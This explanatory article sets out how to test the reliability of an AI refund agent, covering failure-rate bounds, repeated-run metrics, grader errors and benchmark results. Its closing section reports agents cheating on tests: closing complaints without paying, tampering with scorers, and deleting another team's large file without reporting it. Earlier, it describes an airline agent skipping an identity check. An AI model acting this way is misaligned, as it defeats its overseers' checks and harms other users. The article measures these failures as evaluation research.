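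*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), from the AI company Plurai, takes a similar approach but uses ordinary program code instead of logical formulas. Strong models break a policy into simple questions for a small model to answer, and write a program that combines the answers. One task was to work out which items on a screen a user was referring to. Over five runs, two openly available models using such a program changed their answer at least once for 5% to 7% of the cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the policy directly, did so for 37% and 26%. The programs were also slightly more accurate on this task, although the large models did better on another. *SCOPE* uses no solver or proof. Instead, a strong model judges during development whether the program follows the policy, so if that model misunderstands a rule, the program will probably contain the same error.

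IBM's experiments suggest that a poor translation of the rules can lead to wrong answers. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each of several policies into logic once. Four smaller models then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver worked out the answer. For an airline's baggage fees, the three larger models were right in 94% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy themselves. For income tax, all four models scored exactly 31%. Models of such different ability are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes in reading the questions, so the likely cause is the translated tax policy, which they all shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

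The baggage policy was also incomplete. In 94 of the 300 cases, the solver found two or three permissible fees because the policy didn't specify which of a passenger's bags travelled free. The researchers had the program choose the lowest fee. That is a reasonable commercial decision, but the airline might have chosen differently.

Translating the rules into logic made almost no difference for workplace rules such as not working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The models scored 93% to 97% with the solver and 95% to 96% without it. Once a model has decided whether somebody was under the influence, applying the rule requires no further reasoning.

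## How many tests a reliability figure needs

Even if every refund rule is in a solver, a language model still reads the customer's message, decides which item it concerns and writes the reply. No proof covers those steps, so the shop has to test how often the agent gets them right. Passing 20 of 20 test requests and passing 20,000 of 20,000 both give a score of 100%, but the larger test is much stronger evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

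### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose the agent mishandles a share *p* of all requests, and the shop tests it on *n* requests drawn at random from its traffic. If the cases are independent, the probability that the agent gets all of them right is:

> (1 − p)^n

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing all 100 test cases. The same agent would let down 100 of the shop's customers every month.

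The usual convention is to treat a failure rate as ruled out if an agent with that rate would get a perfect score at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a perfect score leaves open:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from rounding −ln 0.05 (2.996), and the approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper limit because, over many tests, the true failure rate is no higher than the limit calculated this way at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the limit.

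Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the necessary sample sizes for safety tests of AI models. The same numbers apply to refunds:

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Errors a month at that rate | Time in which the shop receives that many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 | 3 months |
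| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1 every ten months | 2.5 years |

Each extra nine in a reliability claim, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, requires ten times as many test cases. Smaller tests often miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of showing no failures on a test with 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety benchmark. With 2,100 prompts, the chance is still 12%.

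For very small tests, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n. In the airline-policy test described earlier, a checker with a corrected policy approved none of 18 incorrect answers. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15%. A checker that approves one in seven incorrect answers would still approve none of 18 about 6% of the time.

### When the test turns up errors

Suppose the agent makes 6 errors in 3,000 requests, an observed rate of 0.2%. To get an upper limit, we look for the failure rate at which an agent would make six errors or fewer only 5% of the time. That is the *p* that solves:

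> Σ (i = 0 to 6) C(3000, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(3000 − i) = 0.05

Here C(3000, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of 3,000. Statistics software can solve this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives about 0.39%. At the observed rate, the shop would expect 20 errors in a month of 10,000 requests, but it should be prepared for as many as 39.

A shortcut for small failure rates is to replace the 3 in 3/n with 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and 11.8 after six. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a shop needs about 3,000 cases if the agent makes no errors and about 4,700 if it makes one. The shop should choose the number of cases before testing, because anyone who keeps testing until a run without errors appears will eventually see such a run.

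An observed rate just below the target is weak evidence that the true rate is below it. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examined when one AI agent can skip another's message without changing its own answer. The researchers wanted 99.9% confidence that answers would change less than 5% of the time, which takes 135 cases with no changed answers (59 for 95% confidence). In five of their settings, the observed rate was so close to 5% that they would have needed between 3,975 and 79,333 cases to confirm that the true rate was below 5%.

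A vendor might repair the causes of the six errors and then claim a clean record. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce new faults. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. For the refund agent, that means handling 3,000 new requests without an error. Rerunning the old requests would mostly show that the vendor had fixed those six errors.

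### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent's success rate on single steps is much higher than its success rate on whole requests. If a request takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes all of them with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 1,800 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests would then include at least one failed step. For 99% of requests to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

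An agent's steps aren't independent, though, because the model reads the results of earlier steps before it takes the next one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives this as one reason standard statistical bounds don't carry over to agents. Without the independence assumption, the share of requests with no failed step could be anywhere from 80%, if no two failures fall on the same request, to 99%, if all the failures fall on the same 1% of requests.

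A failed step doesn't always make the request fail, since an agent can try again when a search returns nothing. The shop can avoid these complications by scoring whole requests.

### Succeeding in every attempt

Two customers with the same broken kettle should get the same decision. An average success rate doesn't show whether they will, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over all the tasks. Malik and colleagues reported that Fujitsu's contract checker got 92.1% of decisions right in all ten runs, which is a pass^10 of 92.1%.

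To estimate pass^k for one task, run the task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. Then calculate:

> pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose the agent handles the kettle request correctly in 8 of 10 runs, and the shop wants to know pass^3. There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of ten, and 56 ways to pick three out of the eight successes, so the estimate is 56/120, or 47%.

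*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k, as in 0.8^3 = 51%, overstates pass^k on average. If the true success rate is 80%, ten runs will sometimes show 90% and sometimes 70%. Compared with the true value of 0.51, the cube of 0.9 is 0.22 too high and the cube of 0.7 is only 0.17 too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

Vendors may also quote the similarly written pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include at least one success. The measure makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can run automatic tests on each attempt and keep one that works, but not for issuing refunds, where each attempt sends money to a customer.

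Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. On a test with ten requests, an erratic agent might get each one right 80% of the time, while a steady agent always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. Both average 80%, but pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%, for the erratic agent and 80% for the steady one.

If each customer asks only once, both agents would make about 2,000 mistakes a month on requests like these. The steady agent's mistakes are easier to deal with, because the shop can find the two kinds of request it gets wrong and send them to an employee, whereas the erratic agent could fail any customer. So pass^k helps judge how predictable an agent is, but the average determines the number of mistakes.

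Because an agent's success rate varies between tasks, raising a benchmark's average score to the power *k* underestimates pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged about 61% on the retail tasks that Yao and colleagues wrote, and 0.61^8 is about 2%. Its measured pass^8 was about 25%, because it succeeded nearly every time on some of the tasks.

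### Three thousand runs of a hundred requests

The limit of 3/*n* assumes *n* independent cases. A vendor could run 100 different requests 30 times each, find no errors, and report 3,000 successes. But if the agent's success depends mainly on the request, repeating each one adds almost no information. The vendor has effectively tested 100 cases, so the failure rate could be as high as 3%, rather than 0.1%. For the shop, that means up to 300 errors a month, rather than 10.

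Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty of an average score. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each:

> variance = V/M + W/(M × N)

*V* measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and *W* measures how much the results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the part with *W*, while adding tasks shrinks both parts.

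One simulated example has 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and each task's true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average score was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the true average would probably lie within about 5 points of 48%. The correct calculation gives a standard error of 7.3 points, which widens the range to more than 14 points either way.

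Running each task more times would hardly have helped. For tasks like these, the formula gives an expected standard error of 6.8 points with 20 runs per task and 6.5 points with 100. Running 400 different tasks once each would lower it to 2.5 points.

The size of the mistake depends on how much the tasks differ. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times under each condition, ranges calculated from single attempts were about 1.5 times too narrow. The researchers instead drew random sets of 15 tasks from their data, keeping all five runs of each task together, and measured how much the average varied. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the same method on a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each. The method fails after a perfect score, because every set drawn is also perfect and the range shrinks to zero. The shop should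 then use 3/n, where *n* is the number of different tasks.

Cases that are merely similar cause a milder version of the same problem. Test writers often start from a template and produce many variations, such as 25 ways of asking for a refund on a kettle. If an agent fails on one of them, it is more likely to fail on the others. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of cases by:

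> 1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of cases per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. So 3,000 test requests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.34%.

### Different customers, a new model, a careless grader

A limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose the shop drew its 3,000 test requests from last autumn's traffic, and the agent handled all of them correctly. Only 15 of them were gift returns. In January, gift returns make up 2,000 of the 10,000 requests. Fifteen correct results can't rule out a failure rate as high as 18%, so the agent could mishandle about 360 gift returns that month, even though the overall limit was 10 errors in 10,000 requests. To rule out a failure rate of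 1% for gift returns, the owner would need to test about 300 of them without a failure.

Kaur argues that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in real use, because they may all occur in situations that the test barely covered. Tests can differ greatly from real use. The prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 questions from real users. (Those users were mostly not trying to cause harm, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.) Smaller differences matter too. In *ReliabilityBench*'s tests (Gupta, 2025), success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests included rewordings, distractions and corrections.

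After a model update, developers also have to estimate the agent's failure probabilities again from new runs, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* points out. This applies even if the new model is better on average. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's performance on 104 banking-support tasks before and after extra training. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were probably chance, but the shop can't assume that an agent with a higher score still handles everything the old one did.

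Confirming a small improvement also takes a lot of testing. According to Kaur, a test needs about 3,700 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain on a typical benchmark takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and a one-point gain takes 36.

These calculations also assume that the results are graded correctly. With thousands of cases, the grader is often another language model. Suppose the refund agent makes 6 errors in 3,000 requests, and the grader wrongly marks 1% of the correct refunds as errors. That adds about 30 false errors, so the reported rate depends more on the grader than on the agent. Missed errors are worse for the shop. If the grader misses a third of them, a report of no errors in 3,000 requests supports an upper limit of 0.15%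 on the error rate instead of 0.1%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes correcting for this by comparing the failure rate that a model judge reports with a threshold adjusted for the judge's mistakes. To learn how often the judge errs, the shop would need its experienced clerk to grade a sample as well. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which calculates upper limits on how often agents succeed at choosing tools, included a check of this kind. Its model judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 outcomes, and correcting the mistakes moved two of the limits by up to five percentage points. An error of that size may not matter when an agent fails half the time, but it is too large to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

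### One failure in a billion hours

The most demanding reliability targets would take too long to verify by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if one system in each of 1,000 aircraft meets this target for 30 years, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

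In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the system would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years. Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining faults become rarer and take longer to find. For one program, they estimated that the last fault the developers needed to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

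Systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day and 16 days for a system that gets one a month. The refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since it gets a request about every four minutes and a vendor can test many copies at once. A test with 300,000 simulated refunds is feasible.

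But the simulation then has to be right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper after nearly two decades and noted that cheap computing had made much larger tests possible, so doubts about the test environment and the grading mattered more. They also objected to readers who took their work to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available for it.

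Their 1993 paper also has a simple rule for what a clean record says about the future. If we start out knowing nothing about a system, and it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 correct refunds in a row, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct, and a 23% chance that the next 10,000, a full month's worth, will all be correct.

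We seldom know nothing, however. Conservative Bayesian inference is a family of methods that combine test results with earlier evidence, while assuming the worst about everything that the evidence leaves open. In a simple version, reviews and proofs give the buyer a probability θ that the software has no faults at all. To be conservative, the buyer assumes that otherwise its failure rate is just above the limit *b* that the buyer wants to rule out. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the failure rate is within the limit is at least:

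> θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the buyer wants to be 95% sure. This takes about 29,400 clean tests if θ starts at 50%, or about 7,500 if it starts at 90%.

This approach suits the tool-call check much better than the model. A short program that somebody has reviewed and proved correct may well have no faults, but there is no reason to believe that a language model never misreads a message. Even for the check, 90% would be hard to justify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They had already shown in 1993 how much the result depends on the starting belief. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, a person essentially has to believe it beforehand.

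More recent methods relax some of the other assumptions. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for clustered failures by treating the chance of failing straight after another failure as a separate unknown. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that apply evidence from before a software change to the new version. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. That is hard to accept for a language model, because an update can make it worse at 28 out of 104 tasks.

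### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the lists then get long.

Suppose the shop's clerk has recorded the right action for 99 past requests. For each request, the model scores every possible action (refund, refuse or pass to an employee) by how badly it seems to fit. The shop takes the 90th smallest of the 99 right actions' scores as its threshold. When a new request arrives, the software lists every action that scores at or below the threshold. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right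 action on the list.

That 90% is an average over all requests, so the rate may be much lower for some of them. If 80% of requests are ordinary and their lists always contain the right action, the lists for the other 20% could miss it half the time. The guarantee also counts whatever action the clerk recorded as the right one, and it no longer holds when new requests stop resembling the ones used to set the threshold, as they might in January.

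The shop would probably let the agent act alone when the list has only one action, which is where the guarantee is easiest to misread. The guarantee allows up to about 1,000 of 10,000 lists to lack the right action. If 5,000 lists have a single action and all 1,000 misses are among them, the agent will be wrong in 20% of the cases it handles alone.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) aims for a guarantee closer to what the shop needs. A model judge decides some cases automatically and leaves the rest to people. The method searches for the largest share of cases the judge can decide while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence. The paper notes that repeated attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, and it reports that a test set of 13 tasks couldn't support any such guarantee. By the formula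 for a perfect score, even 13 independent tasks with no errors would leave open a failure rate as high as 21%.

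## Testing an agent the way it will be used

Three thousand test cases are of little use if they are the wrong cases or if the grader counts bad refunds as good ones. To test its agent before customers use it, the shop needs a copy of its order records, a payment tool that moves no money, and a procedure for choosing, running and grading requests.

A test should cover the whole system, including the script and the tool-call check, because the same language model can perform much better or worse depending on the software around it. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on one benchmark when it was run with different software.

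### Choosing the requests

Most of the test should be a random sample of real requests. Employees who make up requests tend to write clear messages about one item, while customers forget their order number or complain about two parcels at once. A test with only clear requests will make the agent look more reliable than it will be with customers.

The shop can't just replay old conversations, because the agent may ask something the employee didn't, and the transcript won't contain an answer. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, instead has a second language model play the customer. Each task gives that model a persona and a goal, and gives the agent a database and a written policy. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. It may volunteer an order number that the real customer left out, or thank the agent for refunding the wrong item. Someone has to read a few dozen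 of the conversations to find these mistakes.

A random sample will contain few of the cases that cost the most, so the shop should add them on purpose. These might include parcels on day 30 and day 31, a refund of exactly $200, a customer who asks for $250 in two halves, a cancelled card, and a stranger with a "very verified" email. The stranger matters because the fullest test of this kind so far, by Rabanser and colleagues, deliberately left out attacks, so a good score on their measures is no evidence that an agent can resist a liar.

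The shop should score the added difficult cases separately. If the agent gets 294 of 300 random requests right (98%) and 70 of 100 difficult ones (70%), the combined score is 91%, which understates its accuracy on the shop's ordinary traffic and overstates its accuracy on difficult cases.

### Writing the answer key first

Before anyone runs the agent, an experienced clerk should write down the correct final records for each case. For the broken kettle, that means one $80 refund to the original card and no other change to order 17. A program can then compare the records after the agent's run with the clerk's version. τ-bench and Gupta's ReliabilityBench both grade this way. In ReliabilityBench, a flight booking counts only if the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. Because the program checks only the final records, the agent can look up the order before or after it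 asks the customer a question.

Errors in the answer key can ruin a test. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks were faulty, so a flawless agent marked wrong on all 24 would have scored 52%. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence ratings also looked more accurate, since an agent that solves a task and says so appears overconfident if the key is wrong. But consistency didn't reliably improve, so a buyer can't correct for a bad key by adding a few points to every score.

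An agent will often "fail" a faulty task in the same way on every run, so the clerk should read those failures first. HAL's team found several grading errors by scoring results by hand. The clerk should also read some of the passes, because an answer key that accepts a wrong refund produces no failures and is harder to find.

It also helps to have a second clerk write the key for a sample of cases without seeing the first clerk's answers. Where the two differ, the policy is often unclear. For example, no clerk can write the right outcome for the kettle that failed on day 45 until the owner decides which rule takes precedence. If a case has several right outcomes, as when a customer would accept either a refund or a new kettle, the key has to list them all.

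### Repeating and rewording

Next, the shop runs each case several times. If the agent passes some runs and fails others, the outcome depends partly on chance. The shop has to restore the records before every run. Otherwise, on the second run, the agent sees that the kettle has already been refunded, correctly refuses to refund it again, and is marked as failing. A case that passes once and then fails every time is a sign that the records weren't restored.

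Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences found in real messages. They can tell the simulated customer to keep the same style throughout the conversation. If the agent succeeds less often on the new versions, it was relying on the original wording.

The rewording can change the meaning, though. In one published example of a heavier rewrite, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total", which could include hand luggage. An agent that books two checked bags might be behaving sensibly but would still fail. The clerk should compare each new version with the original before the test.

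With Gupta's rewordings, which also included distractions and corrections, failures rose from 5 to 19 in 160 attempts. The test used only 20 tasks and a model since replaced by newer ones, so those rates don't apply to a current agent. The result still gives the shop a reason to include customers who correct themselves in its tests, such as one who writes "sorry, I meant the toaster".

### Breaking the tools

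Tools fail in ordinary use, so the test should make them fail too. Rabanser and colleagues set a fault rate of 20%. Of the faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% refusals because of too many requests and 15% network failures. The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty responses. When a fault occurs, a good agent tries again or tells the customer that it can't see the order at the moment, instead of taking an empty response as proof that the order doesn't exist.

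Most models scored close to 100% on this part, but the test was milder than the fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software makes up to three attempts to recover before it gives the agent an error. Those attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls in which the agent receives an error is:

> 0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

That is about one call in 48. In a run with ten calls, the agent would have roughly a 19% chance of meeting at least one error.

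Gupta's agents faced faults more directly. Those with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while those that also wrote critiques of their own failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more self-criticism makes an agent more robust.

The shop should worry most about a timeout that occurs after the refund has gone through. A real payment service can send the $80 and then lose its reply, so an agent that tries again could send a second refund. Neither test includes this fault, because in both published procedures a tool that times out has not run, which makes trying again safe. The shop should build a test tool that completes the refund but loses the reply, then check the records for a second refund.

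The last change is to the format of the data. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, wrapped responses in an extra layer, and turned "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". The meaning stayed the same, so a competent agent should do equally well. For the shop, the dangerous change is from 2027-04-03 to 04/03/2027, which an agent could read as 4 March, making a recent delivery look a month older. This mistake would show up as wrong refusals only in the reformatted runs. The tool-call check may make the same mistake if it reads the same field, which is another reason to test the system as a whole.

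### Grading the route as well as the result

Correct records at the end don't prove that the agent followed the rules. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller really is the account holder, so the booking ends up correct, but anyone who guessed a reference could have gained access the same way. Catching this requires searching the log of tool calls for broken rules as well as checking the final records.

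The agent's messages need grading too. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused him the discount, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Comparing database records would not have caught the error, because the chatbot hadn't changed any.

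Checking for rule violations can't replace checking against the answer key either. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the rule on financial accuracy covers refunds larger than the customer's payment, credits of the wrong value and incorrect charges. It doesn't mention refunds that are too small. A $60 refund for a working toaster would probably pass, although it would be wrong according to the answer key for the kettle.

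### When a model does the grading

A program can check dates and amounts, but messages have to be read, and when there are thousands of runs, another language model usually reads them. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to grade agents, some of which were two years newer. They gave it the full record of each run and a list of rules, and required it to quote its evidence for every violation. That requirement is worth copying because a clerk can look up the quotation and dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

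Judges make several kinds of mistakes. They may flag an agent for revealing personal data when the customer has asked to see their own booking, so the instructions to GPT-4o forbid this. A judge that sees only the conversation may accept the agent's claim "I've refunded your $80" even though the payment call failed. In the LeanGuard experiment, the judge missed consent that was in a record it couldn't read. If the judge and the agent are the same model, they may misread the policy in the same way.

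Checking a judge takes two samples. Suppose it reads 3,000 runs and flags 60 of them. The clerk reads all 60 and confirms 45. The clerk also reads 300 of the other 2,940 runs, chosen at random, and finds 3 violations that the judge missed. That suggests about 29 missed violations in total:

> 45 + 2,940 × (3 / 300) ≈ 74

The estimated violation rate is 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% the judge reported. With only three misses in the sample, the 95% upper limit for missed violations is about 76, which would put the total near 121, or 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the runs the judge cleared, which many people would not think to read.

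The clerk should grade the runs before seeing the judge's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence the grades. A vendor's claim that its judge "agrees with humans 97% of the time" is weak evidence, because in this example a judge that cleared every run would agree with the clerk about 97.5% of the time.

Government testers have faced the same problem when looking for agents that cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but does not catch the cases that were missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested its judge on examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the judge missed, and it treats its counts as lower bounds.

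### Fifteen models under the same tests

Rabanser and colleagues applied most of this procedure to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

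The team publishes its scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. These airline results come from its pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the right end state | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
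| Outcome consistency (1 = same result every time) | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Success kept after rewording | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Success kept with tool faults | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success kept with new data formats | 93.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Calibration (1 = confidence matches success) | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

The consistency scores are surprisingly close, given how much better the newest of these models is. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, so a task scores 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. The overall score is the average across tasks.

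These three sets of figures fit three runs of each task, not the five in the paper's protocol. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had seven such tasks, GPT-5.2 had six and GPT-5.5 had five. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck.

The same arithmetic shows how many of the 26 tasks each model completed in all three runs, which is more useful to a buyer. GPT-5.5 did so on 18 or 19 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 12 or 13, and Claude 3 Haiku on three at most. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed the same 16 or more tasks in every run.

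This matters for the study's main conclusion, that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency measure to be independent of accuracy, which makes sense for studying consistency. But if a shop replaced an agent that consistently failed with one that consistently succeeded, it would see a huge improvement, and this score would hardly change. The conclusion is stronger on GAIA, where reliability barely rose. Agents there also varied widely in how much computing they used for the same question.

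The models differed more in how they handled reworded requests than in how they handled tool faults. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from about 60% to 53% when the customers wrote more casually, while GPT-5.5's average didn't fall. Several models' success rates fell more on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent having few tools to choose from, so that a slight misreading often still leads to the same tool call. On the open web, it can start a different search. The refund agent is more like the airline agent.

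Confidence ratings have become more accurate. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 67 points for Claude 3 Haiku, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. But to decide which refunds a person should review, the shop needs ratings that are lower for the requests the agent gets wrong. In random pairs of one successful and one failed run, GPT-5.5 had given the successful run the higher rating 72% of the time, and GPT-5.2 had done so 57% of the time, barely better than chance. On the airline tasks, according to the paper, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by setting aside the cases they had rated lowest.

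Violations have also become rarer since 2024, but wrong charges and refunds are still the most common kind. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, which is consistent with 5 runs out of 78. The average severity implies that the judge rated at least one of those five as highly severe. For an agent that only pays refunds, that is the most worrying result in the study.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They tested agents on two benchmarks with one agent design for each, the choice of measures was partly subjective, and a language model judged the violations. Setting the temperature to zero where possible may have made the agents look steadier than they would be in normal use. There were also only 26 airline tasks, and an agent that passed 26 independent tasks could still have a failure rate of about 11%.

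The study has no repeated-run scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which aren't among its 15 models. HAL has paused adding new models to its main leaderboard. A buyer whose vendor uses one of these three models should ask the vendor for repeated runs of the actual agent, or carry them out.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and a confidence of 100% would be accurate for it. So one could argue that the way to get a reliable agent is to wait for a more capable model, and that measuring reliability separately is a distraction.

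Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it. Below 100%, the shop can't tell from accuracy alone whether it has a steady agent, whose failures it can send to an employee, or an erratic one. They add that perfect scores will remain rare because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The second part of the reply is weak for a refund shop, because its requests don't get harder when researchers build harder tests. A strong enough model could plausibly handle nearly all of them, and the gains from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 took less than five months. A better reply is that a perfect score covers only the requests and conditions that were tested. Only more testing can show whether the agent would do as well with casual wording, a lost payment reply or a new date format. Some of the remaining failures would also do more harm than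 others. At 99.9% accuracy the shop would have ten failures a month, and ten payments to strangers would be much worse than ten late replies.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the shop counts a complaint as resolved when the agent closes it. An agent that closes every complaint without paying anyone will score 100%.

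Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

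| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this list is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

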